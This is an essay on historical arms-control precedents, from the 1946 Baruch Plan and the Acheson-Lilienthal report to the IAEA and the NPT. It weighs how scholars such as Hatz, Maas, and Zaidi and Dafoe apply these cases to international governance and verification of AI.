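# Historical precedents in the case for AI arms control, from the Baruch Plan to the Chemical Weapons Convention

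## The precedents and Maas's three lessons from nuclear weapons

Since 1945 governments have tried several times to put dangerous technologies under common rules. In 1946 the United States proposed that an international body run atomic energy, but the plan failed. Later treaties restricted who may hold nuclear weapons, banned biological and chemical ones, and capped or abolished classes of American and Soviet missiles. People who worry about artificial intelligence (AI) now cite these attempts as precedents. Some of them, a loose arms-control school of writers and campaigners, want international agreements that limit advanced AI and check whether the parties comply, modeled on weapons treaties.

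Their proposals vary a good deal, and Sophia Hatz's *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) describes many of them. Three founders of OpenAI asked in 2023 for an oversight body like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the nuclear inspectorate. Cullen O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace", modelled on President Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace", would have states regulate the most capable AI at home, share its benefits, and withhold essential inputs from countries that stay outside. A Hoover Institution (2026) working paper draws a parallel with the late 1950s and early 1960s and calls for a superpower détente based on AI arms control. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, the AI company Anthropic cites the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty as an example of successful verification, but adds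 that such regimes "took decades to build both the infrastructure and the trust", and that AI leaves less time.

Others want the comparison dropped. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, argues that nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy. McNamara (2024), in *Nuclear arms control policies and safety in artificial intelligence*, finds that some welcome the analogies as an aid to understanding strategic competition, while others think they distract from what is new about AI.

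### The precedents

| Year | Agreement | What it covers | Who inspects | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1946 | Baruch Plan | All dangerous atomic activity | The proposed international authority | Never adopted |
| 1957 | IAEA founded | Peaceful nuclear energy | IAEA | Still at work |
| 1968 | Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) | Spread of nuclear weapons | IAEA, in states without the weapons | In force since 1970 |
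| 1972 | SALT I and the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty | US and Soviet missile launchers and missile defences | Each side, mainly by satellite | US left the ABM Treaty in 2002 |
| 1972 | Biological Weapons Convention | Biological weapons | Nobody | In force since 1975; secret Soviet breach |
| 1987 | INF Treaty | US and Soviet ground-launched missiles of medium range | Each side's inspectors | Missiles destroyed; treaty abandoned in 2019 |
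| 1993 | Chemical Weapons Convention | Chemical weapons | Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons | In force since 1997 |
| 2010 | New START | US and Russian strategic nuclear forces | Each side's inspectors | Expired in February 2026 |

These agreements serve different purposes. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2022) distinguishes among non-proliferation regimes, which keep a technology out of most hands; bans on producing or stockpiling a weapon; limits on numbers; and rules on use in war. A writer who cites "arms control" as a precedent for AI may mean any of these. Nuclear arms control is also in poor shape. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) notes that New START lapsed without a successor and that the 2026 NPT review conference ended without consensus.

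Verification means gathering and judging evidence on whether a party is keeping an agreement. It needs something an outsider can count. Under SALT I, each superpower counted the other's silos and submarines by satellite. Under New START, inspectors visited bases. IAEA inspectors measure nuclear material and compare the result with the state's records.

Much of what inspectors would like to count is dual-use, meaning that it has both peaceful and military uses. An enrichment plant can make reactor fuel or bomb fuel with the same machines, and a fermenter can grow vaccine or anthrax. Inspectors therefore have to find out how the equipment is used, which requires much closer access than confirming that it exists. AI is hard to inspect because the same model can serve an insurance office and a military targeting team, and a satellite can't photograph a copy of it. Two of the writers in Hatz's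 review suggest ways to reduce the problem. Hickey draws on the INF Treaty to recommend making permitted and restricted AI systems technically easier to tell apart. Baker thinks the problem could become no harder than those nuclear inspectors have handled before, provided that verifiers monitor the chips and prepare their methods early.

Politics may matter more than technique in verification. According to a commentary from Uppsala University (2026), verification depends on "mutual trust at a moment of high mutual vulnerability", a condition that held from the late Cold War until post-Soviet optimism collapsed. SALT I doesn't fit this claim well, because the two governments trusted each other little in 1972. Satellites suited them because neither had to admit the other's inspectors. The claim is more convincing for agreements that need inspectors on the ground.

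### Hatz's review of forty-three works

Hatz, a peace researcher at Uppsala, mapped how scholars use the nuclear record. Hatz searched two citation databases, a preprint server and the open web for English-language work that pairs AI with terms such as "arms control", "IAEA" or "Atoms for Peace", and found more through reference lists. The review included works that were mainly about AI risk or governance and drew explicitly on the nuclear domain. It excluded those that engaged too thinly with any nuclear case or theory, recommended nothing, or argued for extending existing law to particular AI applications such as autonomous weapons. Forty-three works remained. Because the sample would leave out a scholar who studied the nuclear record, found nothing in it for AI and had no advice to give, it limits what one can infer from the result.

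The works fall into four problem areas. The first is the early years of a transformative technology, such as the period when physicists knew that a bomb was possible but nobody had one. Toby Ord argues from Soviet spying on the Manhattan Project that AI safety work should not wait until powerful AI is close, because rivals would be close behind even under Los Alamos security. In the second area, international security and strategy, Stafford and co-authors model a race that combines the security dilemma of an arms race with the uncertainty of a patent race. They find that safety investment can raise the total risk, since it encourages a competitor to deploy a less mature system sooner. The third area is a large body of work that proposes international institutions and agreements, often modeled on the IAEA, with verification as a persistent concern. Work in the newest area, domestic safety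 regulation, draws on nuclear power and aviation for rules on liability and incident reports, and for the principle that a developer must show that risk stays below a set threshold.

Critics object that AI is too unlike a bomb for such lessons to hold, because it is a general-purpose technology, mostly in private hands and made of software. Hatz replies that much of this literature does not rely on close similarity. Some authors borrow concepts for strategy. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues adapt mutual assured destruction into "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", in which each power could deter the other from a bid for dominance by threatening to attack its AI infrastructure. Others look for warnings, and differences can help them, because it is useful to learn that a policy that worked for nuclear weapons would fail for AI. History also widens the range of policies people are willing to consider.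 Niels Bohr proposed international control of atomic energy to Churchill and Roosevelt in person, which makes it harder to dismiss an equally large proposal for chips as unthinkable.

This is a good defence of reading nuclear history, but it isn't enough to support the case for AI arms control. Someone who argues that inspectors could police AI because they police uranium is proposing to transfer a policy from one field to the other, which, as Hatz grants, requires the two fields to be closely similar.

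### Maas on military AI

One of the forty-three works, *How viable is international arms control for military artificial intelligence?* by the legal scholar Matthijs Maas (2019), directly addresses whether arms control could succeed. It examines attempts to prevent, channel or contain the militarisation of AI and draws three lessons from nuclear weapons. First, norms can counter or slow proliferation once they are institutionalised. Second, organised "epistemic communities" of experts can catalyse arms control. Third, many military AI applications will remain susceptible to "normal accidents", so assurances of "meaningful human control" are largely inadequate.

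Maas's paper is about military AI. Later writers apply lessons of this kind to frontier AI in general, meaning the most capable models whatever their use. This is a large step, because armed forces that agree not to field a weapon lose only that weapon, whereas hospitals and software firms also lose something when general models are limited. Hatz reports that Maas declines to call AI competition as a whole an arms race, because the technology is so general, and that he counts verification among the serious difficulties.

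### Norms against proliferation

A year earlier, Maas (2018), in *Two Lessons from Nuclear Arms Control*, had questioned the common assumptions that AI arms races are inevitable and that states will ignore any governance that conflicts with their interests. His doubts rest on the theory that states do not build every weapon they can. In a 1996 article, the political scientist Scott Sagan offered three explanations of why states seek the bomb: security, domestic politics, and norms about what a respectable state does. France, which first tested a bomb in 1960, could regard it as the mark of a great power. Ukraine inherited Soviet warheads in 1991, but by then the NPT had changed what possession meant. Keeping the warheads would have grouped the new state with outlaw states, and Ukraine gave them up.

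The overall numbers also support this. President Kennedy warned in 1963 that there might be fifteen or twenty nuclear powers by 1975, and today there are nine. It is unclear how much of that the norm explains. *The Strategic Logic of the AI Arms Race* (2026) attributes the limited spread to a much larger apparatus, including the American nuclear umbrella, NATO and export controls, and describes that order as gradually crumbling. The NPT may also have attracted states that never wanted a bomb. Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu allowed for this in a 2016 statistical study and still found that the treaty had curbed proliferation, which is about as good an answer as such data can give.

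Military AI has the beginnings of similar norms. Saltini and Pan (2024), in *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop*, report that the American and Chinese leaders jointly affirmed in November 2024 that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Sixty countries have endorsed a political declaration on responsible military use of AI, according to *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*.

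But scarcity helped the nuclear norm, since nobody can make a bomb without plutonium or enriched uranium. *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, published in AI Frontiers, points out that AI has no input that governments can so easily keep from others. The closest is compute, the chips and processing that train and run models. A commentary in War on the Rocks concludes that non-possession and non-transfer, the principles of the NPT, cannot guide AI governance because the code is too diffuse and too widely available. A less demanding norm could avoid this problem. *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (Scharre and Lamberth, 2022) considers a ban on all military AI likely infeasible but still sees specific cases where arms control is possible. A rule about conduct, such as keeping AI out of launch decisions, doesn't depend on controlling a scarce material.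 The lesson therefore seems more relevant to rules of use than to limits on possession, and it gives little reason to expect that norms alone could keep capable AI in few hands.

### Expert communities

In the late 1950s a group of American strategists, including Thomas Schelling, came to think that missile defence was dangerous. If each side can destroy the other even after being attacked, neither gains by striking first, and a working defence upsets that balance. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the ABM Treaty and gave up nationwide missile defence.

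Emanuel Adler's 1992 article on the origins of nuclear arms control explains how theorists' ideas became American and Soviet policy. Adler uses the concept of an epistemic community, a network of professionals with recognised expertise who share beliefs about cause and effect and about what policy should achieve. Nobody had fought a war in which both sides had nuclear weapons, so leaders relied on the experts' models instead of experience. The American community developed the ideas, some of its members took them into government, and contacts with Soviet scientists helped bring them to Moscow. Maas draws the lesson that organised experts could influence policy on military AI in a similar way.

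Historians give the experts a smaller role. James Cameron (2020) interprets the 1963 test ban, the NPT and SALT I largely as superpower responses to political crises that had weakened both governments at home and among their allies. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) adds that successful agreements have served several purposes at once without any consensus on what arms control is for. Supporters of the ABM Treaty advanced disarmament, stability and national advantage together, so the treaty could pass without general acceptance of Schelling's doctrine. Schelling's later career fits this reading. By 1985, Cameron recounts, he was complaining in *Foreign Affairs* that arms control had "gone off the tracks", yet Reagan and Gorbachev signed the INF Treaty two years later.

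Maas's verb, "catalyse", is consistent with all this. Experts can have a workable design ready when politicians want one, and without it the opportunity might pass. For AI, it is doubtful whether the experts agree. Adler's strategists shared a theory of what made war likely, but several authors in Hatz's review stress that no comparable consensus exists on the risks of AI.

### Normal accidents and human control

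The sociologist Charles Perrow developed normal accident theory after the meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. *Regulating for 'normal AI accidents'* (Maas, 2018) explains the theory and applies it to AI in more detail. Perrow calls a system complex when its parts interact in ways that operators cannot observe directly and must infer from the system's overall behaviour. A system is tightly coupled when there is "no slack or buffer or give between two items", so that a fault in one part reaches the next before anyone can intervene. In a system that is both complex and tightly coupled, small failures will eventually combine into a large one. Such an accident is "normal" because it follows from how the system is built, however rarely it happens.

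Sagan tested the theory against the record of American nuclear forces in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). In one of his cases, a B-52 carrying hydrogen bombs circled near the early-warning radar at Thule, Greenland, so that its crew could report whether the station was still standing if its signal was lost. The flights were meant to prevent a false alarm. In January 1968 the aircraft caught fire and crashed on the sea ice a few miles from the station. If it had hit the station, commanders would have lost contact with the radar and the aircraft together, which would have looked like the start of a Soviet attack.

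Maas thinks many AI systems may be more prone to such accidents than reactors or aircraft. Their workings are opaque, and they often act faster than a person can intervene. Automatic safeguards add more parts that can fail unnoticed. Operators of a nuclear plant can learn from near misses, but with some AI applications it may be unclear what a near miss would look like. Better tools for explaining a model's decisions would make these systems less opaque, but people would still have too little time to intervene.

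He therefore distrusts "meaningful human control", the demand in debates on autonomous weapons that a person keep real authority over the use of force. In the 2003 Iraq war, American Patriot batteries shot down friendly aircraft that the system had misidentified. People nominally in charge of such a system tend to trust it and approve even wrong requests out of habit. Maas writes that without broader measures, a human in the loop is at best there to take the blame. He would rather loosen the coupling, limit a system's speed or autonomy outside its intended setting, and vary the designs in use so that one flaw does not bring them all down.

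Maas allows exceptions. An algorithm that advises on prison sentences can be badly biased, but courts act slowly enough for someone to catch the error. In healthcare and transport, everyone involved has an interest in safety, which gives them a reason to share lessons. Neither condition holds in battle, where speed is an advantage and the enemy is trying to deceive the system.

The main rival to Perrow's view is high reliability theory, whose proponents studied organisations such as aircraft carrier crews and concluded that training, redundancy and a strong safety culture can keep hazardous systems nearly free of serious accidents. Williams and Yampolskiy (2021) draw on both theories in *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures*. The nuclear record can support either theory. There has been no accidental nuclear detonation in eighty years, which suggests reliability, but Sagan documents many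 occasions when luck seems to have helped. Years without an accident also make it hard to refute a theory that predicts only that one will happen eventually. I would give the near misses more weight because they show safeguards failing in ways their designers had not foreseen, but they do not establish how often AI systems would fail.

Maas's scepticism also applies to norms that states have begun to accept. The United States and China have managed to agree on human control over nuclear use, and a launch decision leaves a person some minutes to think. But if AI has already sorted the warning data, that person may be basing the decision on an error that no one in the room can see.

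### The nuclear frame among fifty-five

Maas later surveyed analogies for AI more broadly. The Institute for Law & AI's *AI is Like…* collects 55 of them, including the brain, a black box and electricity, and sorts them by whether they describe what AI is, how it works, how people relate to it, what it is for, or its side effects. Nuclear weapons appear under uses, as the model for AI as a "critical strategic asset". Policymakers using that frame would focus on geopolitical impact, races between states and global proliferation. Normal accidents belong to a different frame, in which AI is a complex adaptive system.

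The choice of comparison has a limited effect on policy. In a 2011 experiment that Maas cites, people who read about crime as a "virus" were more likely to favour public-health measures than those who read about it as a "beast", but a majority in both groups favoured law and order. Comparisons cause more lasting problems when they become legal definitions. The Outer Space Treaty forbids nuclear weapons in orbit, and the Soviet Union then developed a system that could send them through space without technically putting them in orbit. American export controls of the 1990s set thresholds for "high-performance computers" that did not allow for computers improving.

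Maas advises asking which features of AI an analogy highlights or obscures, what other comparisons could have been used, and which rules and institutions each one favours, rather than looking for the correct metaphor. The nuclear analogy obscures, among other things, that private companies build most AI and that most of it is used for ordinary civilian work.

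## The Acheson-Lilienthal report and the Baruch Plan of 1946

In January 1946 the United Nations General Assembly created an Atomic Energy Commission to propose ways of keeping atomic energy to peaceful uses. The United States, the only country with the bomb, had to decide what to offer. Secretary of State James Byrnes gave the question to a committee under his deputy, Dean Acheson. The committee took technical advice from a board of consultants under David Lilienthal, chairman of the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power agency. The board's leading physicist was J. Robert Oppenheimer, wartime director of the Los Alamos laboratory. Their report, released in March, was the most detailed American plan for what was then called international control, which meant placing atomic energy under an international body instead of leaving it to states.

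### Why the consultants distrusted inspection

Wu (1972), in *The Baruch Plan*, a study for the US Congress, explains why the consultants rejected the obvious plan, which was to let each country run its own atomic industry under inspection if it promised not to make bombs. Most of the steps from ore to bomb are dual-use, so inspectors would have to judge each plant owner's intent and follow the material through every stage. That would take a large force of experts, and the consultants doubted that good physicists would want careers as policemen. Without them, the inspectors would fall behind the people they were watching. So many foreign inspectors would also be "as obnoxious to Americans as to any others". Worst of all, a country that suspected its rival of cheating would have a reason to start a secret programme of its own.

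### The Atomic Development Authority

The Acheson-Lilienthal report proposed transferring dangerous nuclear work from states to an Atomic Development Authority under the UN. The Authority would own the world's uranium and thorium mines, refine the ore, and run the plants and reactors that produce bomb material. It would also do weapons research so that discoveries made elsewhere would not catch it unprepared. States could run research reactors and power stations under licence.

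This arrangement would have made violations much easier to recognise. If only the Authority were allowed to mine uranium, any national uranium mine would break the rules, whatever its purpose. Inspectors would still have had to look for hidden mines and plants, but the consultants thought a secret programme covering every step from mine to bomb would be too big to conceal.

A government could still seize an Authority plant on its own soil. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) explains that the report sought to limit this danger by spreading the plants among countries in a "strategic balance". If the Authority collapsed, no state would be left holding all of them, so each would have less to fear from joining. The consultants also estimated that a state would need about a year after seizing a plant to make enough bombs to pose a serious threat. Other countries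 would see it expel the Authority's staff and could go to war with conventional weapons in the meantime. Lilienthal conceded that the scheme was only a warning device.

The part left to states depended on a technical mistake. The consultants believed they could "denature" uranium and plutonium by mixing in another isotope of the same element, so that the material would still work in a reactor but not in a bomb. Chemistry cannot separate isotopes of one element, so undoing the mixture would take a large and conspicuous plant. The consultants acknowledged in the report that this might change. Other scientists and General Leslie Groves, who had run the bomb project, attacked the idea soon after publication. About 25 years later, Wu found that nobody had demonstrated it, and Zaidi and Dafoe say that it is not technically possible.

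The monopoly on mines had a similar weakness. It assumed that rich uranium ore was rare, but by the 1950s prospectors had found too much of it for control of the mines to work, according to *The Race to Nonproliferation* (Summerscales, 2026), a Los Alamos National Laboratory history. AI proposals can also rely on technical assumptions that turn out to be false. Hickey's idea of making permitted and restricted AI systems easier to tell apart, for instance, works only if engineers can do it, and the leading physicists behind the 1946 plan could not achieve the separation it relied on.

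### Baruch's changes and Gromyko's reply

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier in his mid-seventies, to present the American proposal, largely because Congress trusted him. Baruch did not want to be a "messenger boy" for other people's report, and the plan he read to the Commission on 14 June 1946 differed from it in several ways.

Baruch's most contentious change was to demand "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" for violators that no great power could veto in the Security Council. The consultants had left out sanctions, which they considered a political matter. The United States had insisted on the veto a year earlier because it did not want others to order American forces into action. Acheson and the columnist Walter Lippmann thought the new demand pointless, because if a great power broke the treaty, the others could go to war whatever the Council decided.

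Baruch also left more to private industry by letting mines stay under national or private ownership, with the Authority supervising them. Mining executives had lobbied him against international ownership, and a mining engineer on his delegation doubted that one body could manage all the sources of ore.

According to Zaidi and Dafoe, Baruch also changed the Acheson-Lilienthal proposals by insisting on a survey of Soviet resources before the United States gave up anything comparable. Wu shows that this was a smaller change than it sounds. The Acheson-Lilienthal report had already called control of raw materials "an essential prerequisite for all further progress", and it set no date for the United States to stop making bombs.

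The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, replied five days later with a plan that reversed the order. States would first ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones within three months. Each would punish violators under its own laws, the veto would stay, and a committee would work out how to check compliance. In later talks the Soviet Union accepted periodic inspections of declared plants, but it refused to have inspectors stationed in the country and offered almost nothing on hidden sites.

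### Who gives up what, and when

The consultants had not wanted to write about stages at all, since a timetable would imply distrust of the Soviet Union. They added a section only when Acheson's committee insisted, and it left most of the schedule to negotiation. The American papers never fixed the details, but the order they implied was roughly this:

| Stage | What Washington gives | What Moscow gives | Who can still walk away |
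|---|---|---|---|
| Negotiation | Enough theory for delegates to understand the problem | Nothing yet | Both, at little cost |
| Survey of raw materials | Little; it keeps its bombs, plants and designs | The location of its uranium and thorium, and entry for foreign surveyors | Washington, with the survey in hand; Moscow can leave but cannot take back what it has revealed |
| Authority takes over mines and plants | Its plants and the knowledge needed to run them | Its ore and its own bomb programme | Washington more easily, since it still has bombs and the working plants are on its soil |
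| Completion | Its bombs | Nothing further | Either, by seizing local plants, but each would be about a year from a useful arsenal |

The Acheson-Lilienthal report offered the reassurance that the United States would be ahead if the system broke down in the middle stages of the transition. *Pravda* questioned the same advantage, asking why America should go on making bombs through most of the process.

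Under Gromyko's plan, the United States would have taken the early risk. It would have destroyed its bombs within three months in return for a Soviet promise that nobody could yet check. The Soviet Union could then have stalled over inspection indefinitely, and Soviet negotiators acknowledged that nothing guaranteed a second agreement. The United States would have kept its scientists and could have rebuilt its bombs. But it had sent most of its army home, and until it rebuilt them it would have had little to counter the much larger Soviet army.

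A finer timetable would not have solved this, because the two governments had different things to trade. A country that gives up its bombs can rebuild them, but once it reveals where its uranium is, it can't take that information back. Henry Wallace, the commerce secretary, explained the Soviet position to Truman in July 1946. He wrote that Moscow had two cards, American ignorance of its scientific progress and of its uranium and thorium. By his account, Washington was asking to see both at once and saying that afterwards "we will decide whether we want to continue to play the game".

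### The transparency-security trade-off

Wallace's cards were valuable only while Moscow kept them hidden. In a 2020 article on why arms control is so rare, the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argued more generally that access open enough to prove compliance can also expose the inspected state to attack or espionage. If one government requires more access than the other can safely allow, they will not reach an agreement, even if both would prefer one to an arms race.

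Zaidi and Dafoe think that this trade-off "bit hard" in 1946, and their evidence supports them. American planners struggled to find targets in the Soviet Union, and a survey of its mines and reactors would have given them a list. Soviet leaders had reason to worry about that, since generals including Carl Spaatz and Curtis LeMay argued in those years for using force before the Soviet Union got the bomb. American officials, however, badly needed the information. Groves thought the Soviets would take twenty years to build a bomb, while Vannevar Bush and James Conant, the government's senior science advisers, had said three or four. The Soviet test of August 1949 surprised most American planners.

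The Americans also had something to hide, because full openness would have shown Moscow how weak their nuclear deterrent was. A January 1946 war plan assumed 196 atomic bombs when the country had about seven, and Truman was visibly shocked when he learned the true state of the stockpile in 1947.

The Atomic Development Authority was partly meant to avoid the trade-off, because an international staff that runs a plant does not need to spy on it. The Authority would still have had to search for secret plants. The UN Commission later drafted 21 proposals on inspection, some of which required warrants, but the Soviet Union continued to object.

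### The vote of December 1946

The Soviet Union did not veto the plan in 1946, although writers often say so. The Australian delegation at the United Nations (1946) cabled home on 30 December that the Atomic Energy Commission had approved its report that day by ten votes, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. Zaidi and Dafoe give the correct numbers but place the vote in the Security Council, and say that the abstentions "were understood as an effective veto". The report was sent to the Council only after the vote, by a letter dated 31 December that is listed in the agenda of the UN Security Council's *Hundred and Sixth Meeting* (1947).

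In 1946 the UN Atomic Energy Commission adopted recommendations based largely on the American proposals, but no treaty was ready to sign. In the summer of 1948, the Soviet Union vetoed a Security Council resolution to approve the Commission's reports. The talks continued until November 1949, by which time the Soviet Union had its own bomb.

### Did Baruch wreck a workable plan?

Baruch may bear some of the blame for the plan's failure. Summerscales writes that the Soviets were cautiously interested in the Acheson-Lilienthal report but rejected Baruch's version immediately. Oppenheimer later called the plan "a negotiating position, not a basis for agreement". Bernhard Bechhoefer, a former State Department official whom Wu cites, thought that the fight over the veto let Moscow oppose the plan "for the wrong reason", because it turned a dispute about atomic control into one about the great powers'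 standing in the UN. He also pointed to a 1947 Soviet amendment, which the Americans did not explore, that would have let the control body decide some matters by majority vote.

Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that there were more than enough causes for failure without Baruch. They draw on historians of the Soviet side. David Holloway finds that Stalin was fully committed to a Soviet bomb after August 1945, as do Campbell Craig and Sergey Radchenko. Gromyko said forty years later that Stalin would never have given up the bomb. Gregg Herken writes that Stalin also opposed letting in foreign inspectors.

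The argument that Baruch wrecked a workable plan is the weaker one, because it assumes both that the original would have worked and that Stalin would have accepted it. The problems with denaturing and the later uranium discoveries count against the first assumption, and what historians know of Stalin counts against the second. The Soviet record is thinner than the American one, so that judgment of Stalin could still change. Baruch probably made it easier for Moscow to refuse, but a milder proposal would have run into the same disputes over stages and inspectors.

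Historians also disagree about whether either side meant what it said. Shane Maddock presents the Baruch Plan as an obvious propaganda ploy, while Herken describes a hawkish plan by a man who wanted credit for it. Work by Herken and Barton Bernstein supports the view that the Acheson-Lilienthal group sincerely believed in its scheme. Bernstein notes, however, that American scientists put far more effort that year into winning civilian control of atomic energy at home than into analysing the plans. Craig and Radchenko think that Moscow offered Gromyko's plan for propaganda, and perhaps to learn about the American programme, without expecting anyone to accept it.

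Some of this disagreement is about timing. Truman was interested in international control early in 1946 but had lost interest by the middle of the year, as relations with Moscow worsened. In July he told Baruch not to "throw away our gun" until the rest of the world could not arm. A proposal that its drafters meant sincerely in March could therefore serve mainly as propaganda by the autumn.

### What AI governance writers take from 1946

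Zaidi and Dafoe wrote their paper with technologies such as AI in mind. They find it remarkable that the debate got as far as it did, and conclude that radical proposals can become official policy when a technology is spectacular and ordinary politics seems to have failed. They also conclude that support from hard-headed officials can be crucial but doesn't last. They suggest seeking allies among officials about to leave office, since Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, made his case for international control just before he retired.

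Zaidi and Dafoe think better policymaking would probably not have been enough. They list changes that might have been: Stalin's death in 1945, fewer conflicts of interest in Europe and Asia, military parity between the two powers, leaders far more worried about an arms race, or a successful American attack on the Soviet programme. Treaty drafters could not have brought about any of these. The list is speculative, and Zaidi and Dafoe warn that this is a single case, in which one large shock might have changed the result. They therefore advise studying how people reasoned and reacted, and putting less weight on the outcome.

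They also warn that the setting was unusual. The public had just lived through a catastrophic war and seen what the bomb did to two cities, whereas there may be no such demonstration of AI's dangers before governments have to act. But they judged in 2021 that today's great powers know more about each other and have less directly opposed interests than Truman's America and Stalin's Russia did. New START has since lapsed without a successor, which makes that second judgement look optimistic, at least for Washington and Moscow.

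Benjamin Boudreaux and co-authors at the RAND Corporation (2025), whose argument Hatz summarises, use the Baruch Plan as a warning against agreements that lock in one state's lead. Moscow rejected the plan as an unfair attempt to preserve American dominance. The NPT, they argue, became possible only when each superpower was vulnerable to the other and both gained from stopping the spread of nuclear weapons. The complaint about dominance fits the Soviet objections to the order of stages, but even a fairer plan would have required Stalin to give up his bomb. Their point about vulnerability is stronger, and it is a problem for advocates of arms control. If AI follows the same course, the major powers will agree after a race has made them all vulnerable, too late for a treaty to prevent the race.

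Some recent proposals openly ask the leading state to give up its advantage. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with commentary, concedes that it "cedes the U.S. technological lead in AI" and that verification could leak sensitive information. It is more candid about these drawbacks than Baruch was. It is unclear whether a leading state would accept them, and in 1946 the United States put off giving up its own advantage until the last stage.

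Emery-Xu et al. (2024) revisit international control as an option for AI. Hatz cites them for the objection that governance by a "club" of advanced states could deepen the divide between them and other states. Universal membership, which would seem to address this objection, did not settle the matter for the proposed Atomic Development Authority in 1946. Dmitri Skobeltsyn, a physicist who advised the Soviet delegation, expected that any such body would in reality be American. Who staffs and controls an international AI agency may matter as much as who can join.

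Campaigners use the history more loosely. *Cold War to Code War* (2024), a post by the advocacy group ControlAI, presents the Baruch Plan as the missed alternative to decades of mutual nuclear threat, and says that giving up power under arms control is "largely symbolic". The record of 1946 contradicts this. Bush warned that if America surrendered its monopoly in one step, the Soviet Union would be left militarily superior, and Moscow feared that inspection would expose it to attack. The post's recommendation of verification like that of the SALT agreements, which relied less on inspectors, is better supported. Its suggestion of shared code repositories is riskier, since shared knowledge can help a rival catch up. In August 1945 the US government published the Smyth Report, which described how it had built the bomb. Groves wrongly believed that the report would be of little use to the Soviets,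 whose secret police had it translated and printed 30,000 copies.

The Coalition for a Baruch Plan for AI wants a US-China treaty, and its president, Rufo Guerreschi, describes a campaign aimed at about a dozen people who might persuade President Trump to co-lead it. Oppenheimer's complaint that Washington relied on UN forums and never engaged Moscow directly at the highest level gives this approach some support. Individuals also mattered in 1946, when Stalin largely determined Soviet atomic policy by himself. But Truman's change of mind shows how quickly a leader's support can disappear, and a campaign directed at Washington does nothing to persuade Beijing. The name may not help in Beijing either, because the Soviet Union saw the original Baruch Plan as an American attempt to stay ahead.

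## The IAEA and the Non-Proliferation Treaty as models for AI

In December 1953 President Eisenhower offered the UN General Assembly a much smaller scheme than the Baruch Plan. Under "Atoms for Peace", the nuclear powers would give some of their uranium to an international agency, which would help other countries use it for electricity, medicine and farming. The IAEA followed in 1957. Its statute gives it the job of promoting peaceful nuclear energy and ensuring, as far as possible, that nobody uses it for military purposes (Afina and Lewis 2023, *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI*). The historian Elisabeth Röhrlich writes in *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory* that Eisenhower also wanted to make nuclear technology acceptable despite its risks, draw public attention away from the bomb, and shape the postwar order.

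The proposed Atomic Development Authority would have taken over mines and plants. Under the IAEA, states kept them and the agency inspected, an arrangement that Lilienthal's consultants had rejected in 1946. According to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023), the agency's safeguards (the accounting, monitoring and inspection that detect nuclear material diverted from peaceful use) initially covered only research and experimental reactors. Governments then would have treated an unannounced inspection as a violation of their sovereignty.

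The promotion of nuclear technology moved faster than inspection. Carl Robichaud, who runs a grant programme on nuclear risk, writes in Asterisk that American exports under Atoms for Peace helped spread the ability to make bomb fuel. From the 1950s, a dozen countries, including Sweden, Canada and Australia, seriously considered or pursued nuclear weapons.

### The bargain of 1968

Under the NPT, states without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and to accept IAEA safeguards on all their nuclear material, in return for help with civilian nuclear energy. The states that already had the bomb promised not to pass it on and to negotiate "in good faith" towards disarmament, but the treaty set no deadline. Many governments feared that inspections would put their nuclear industries at a disadvantage, and Baker reports that the nuclear powers eased this worry by volunteering their own commercial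 plants for safeguards.

Robichaud compares the early Non-Proliferation Treaty to a white picket fence. France, China, India, Israel, Pakistan, South Africa, Argentina and Brazil all stayed out at first. The barrier became stronger after India tested a nuclear device in 1974. Exporting countries then agreed on a list of items they would sell only under safeguards, and formed what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group.

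### How safeguards work

A state first declares its nuclear facilities and keeps accounts of the material in each. Much of the work of checking these accounts is simple. Inspectors count fuel assemblies, weigh containers, check radiation and take samples for laboratory analysis. They also put seals and cameras on stored material so that they don't have to measure it again if nobody has touched it. They also check whether the building's design makes it easy to divert material.

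The IAEA aims to detect the loss of a "significant quantity" of nuclear material, its estimate of what a state needs for one bomb. That is 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. Baker cites critics who think a bomb might need only an eighth to half as much. These amounts and the time a state would need to build a weapon determine how often inspectors come, typically every one, three or twelve months.

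Inspectors can't measure everything precisely, so they sample, which works only if they know where the material is stored. Suppose a state has taken a little plutonium from a tenth of the containers in a large store. An inspector who carefully measures one container at random has a 10% chance of noticing. Measuring 22 raises the chance to 1 − 0.9²², or about 90%, and measuring 29 raises it to about 95%. The IAEA aims for a 90 to 95% chance of detection with the most sensitive material, since further measurements add little.

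If the figures don't match, the agency asks for an explanation, measures again or requests wider access. If it can't verify that a state is complying, it can report the state to the UN Security Council, even without proof that the state is building a bomb. In practice, it has mostly reserved referral for cases with clear evidence of a serious violation. The NPT sets no penalties, so the Council's members decide what happens next.

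### Iraq, North Korea and the Additional Protocol

In 1991, after the Gulf War, inspectors learned that Iraq had come close to building a nuclear bomb. Part of the secret programme had operated in buildings next to the ones they had been inspecting. The IAEA's inspection system was never designed to find secret sites. According to Baker, experts think its negotiators expected intelligence agencies to find and report secret plants, doubted that most states could build a complete fuel cycle alone, and considered wider access politically impossible.

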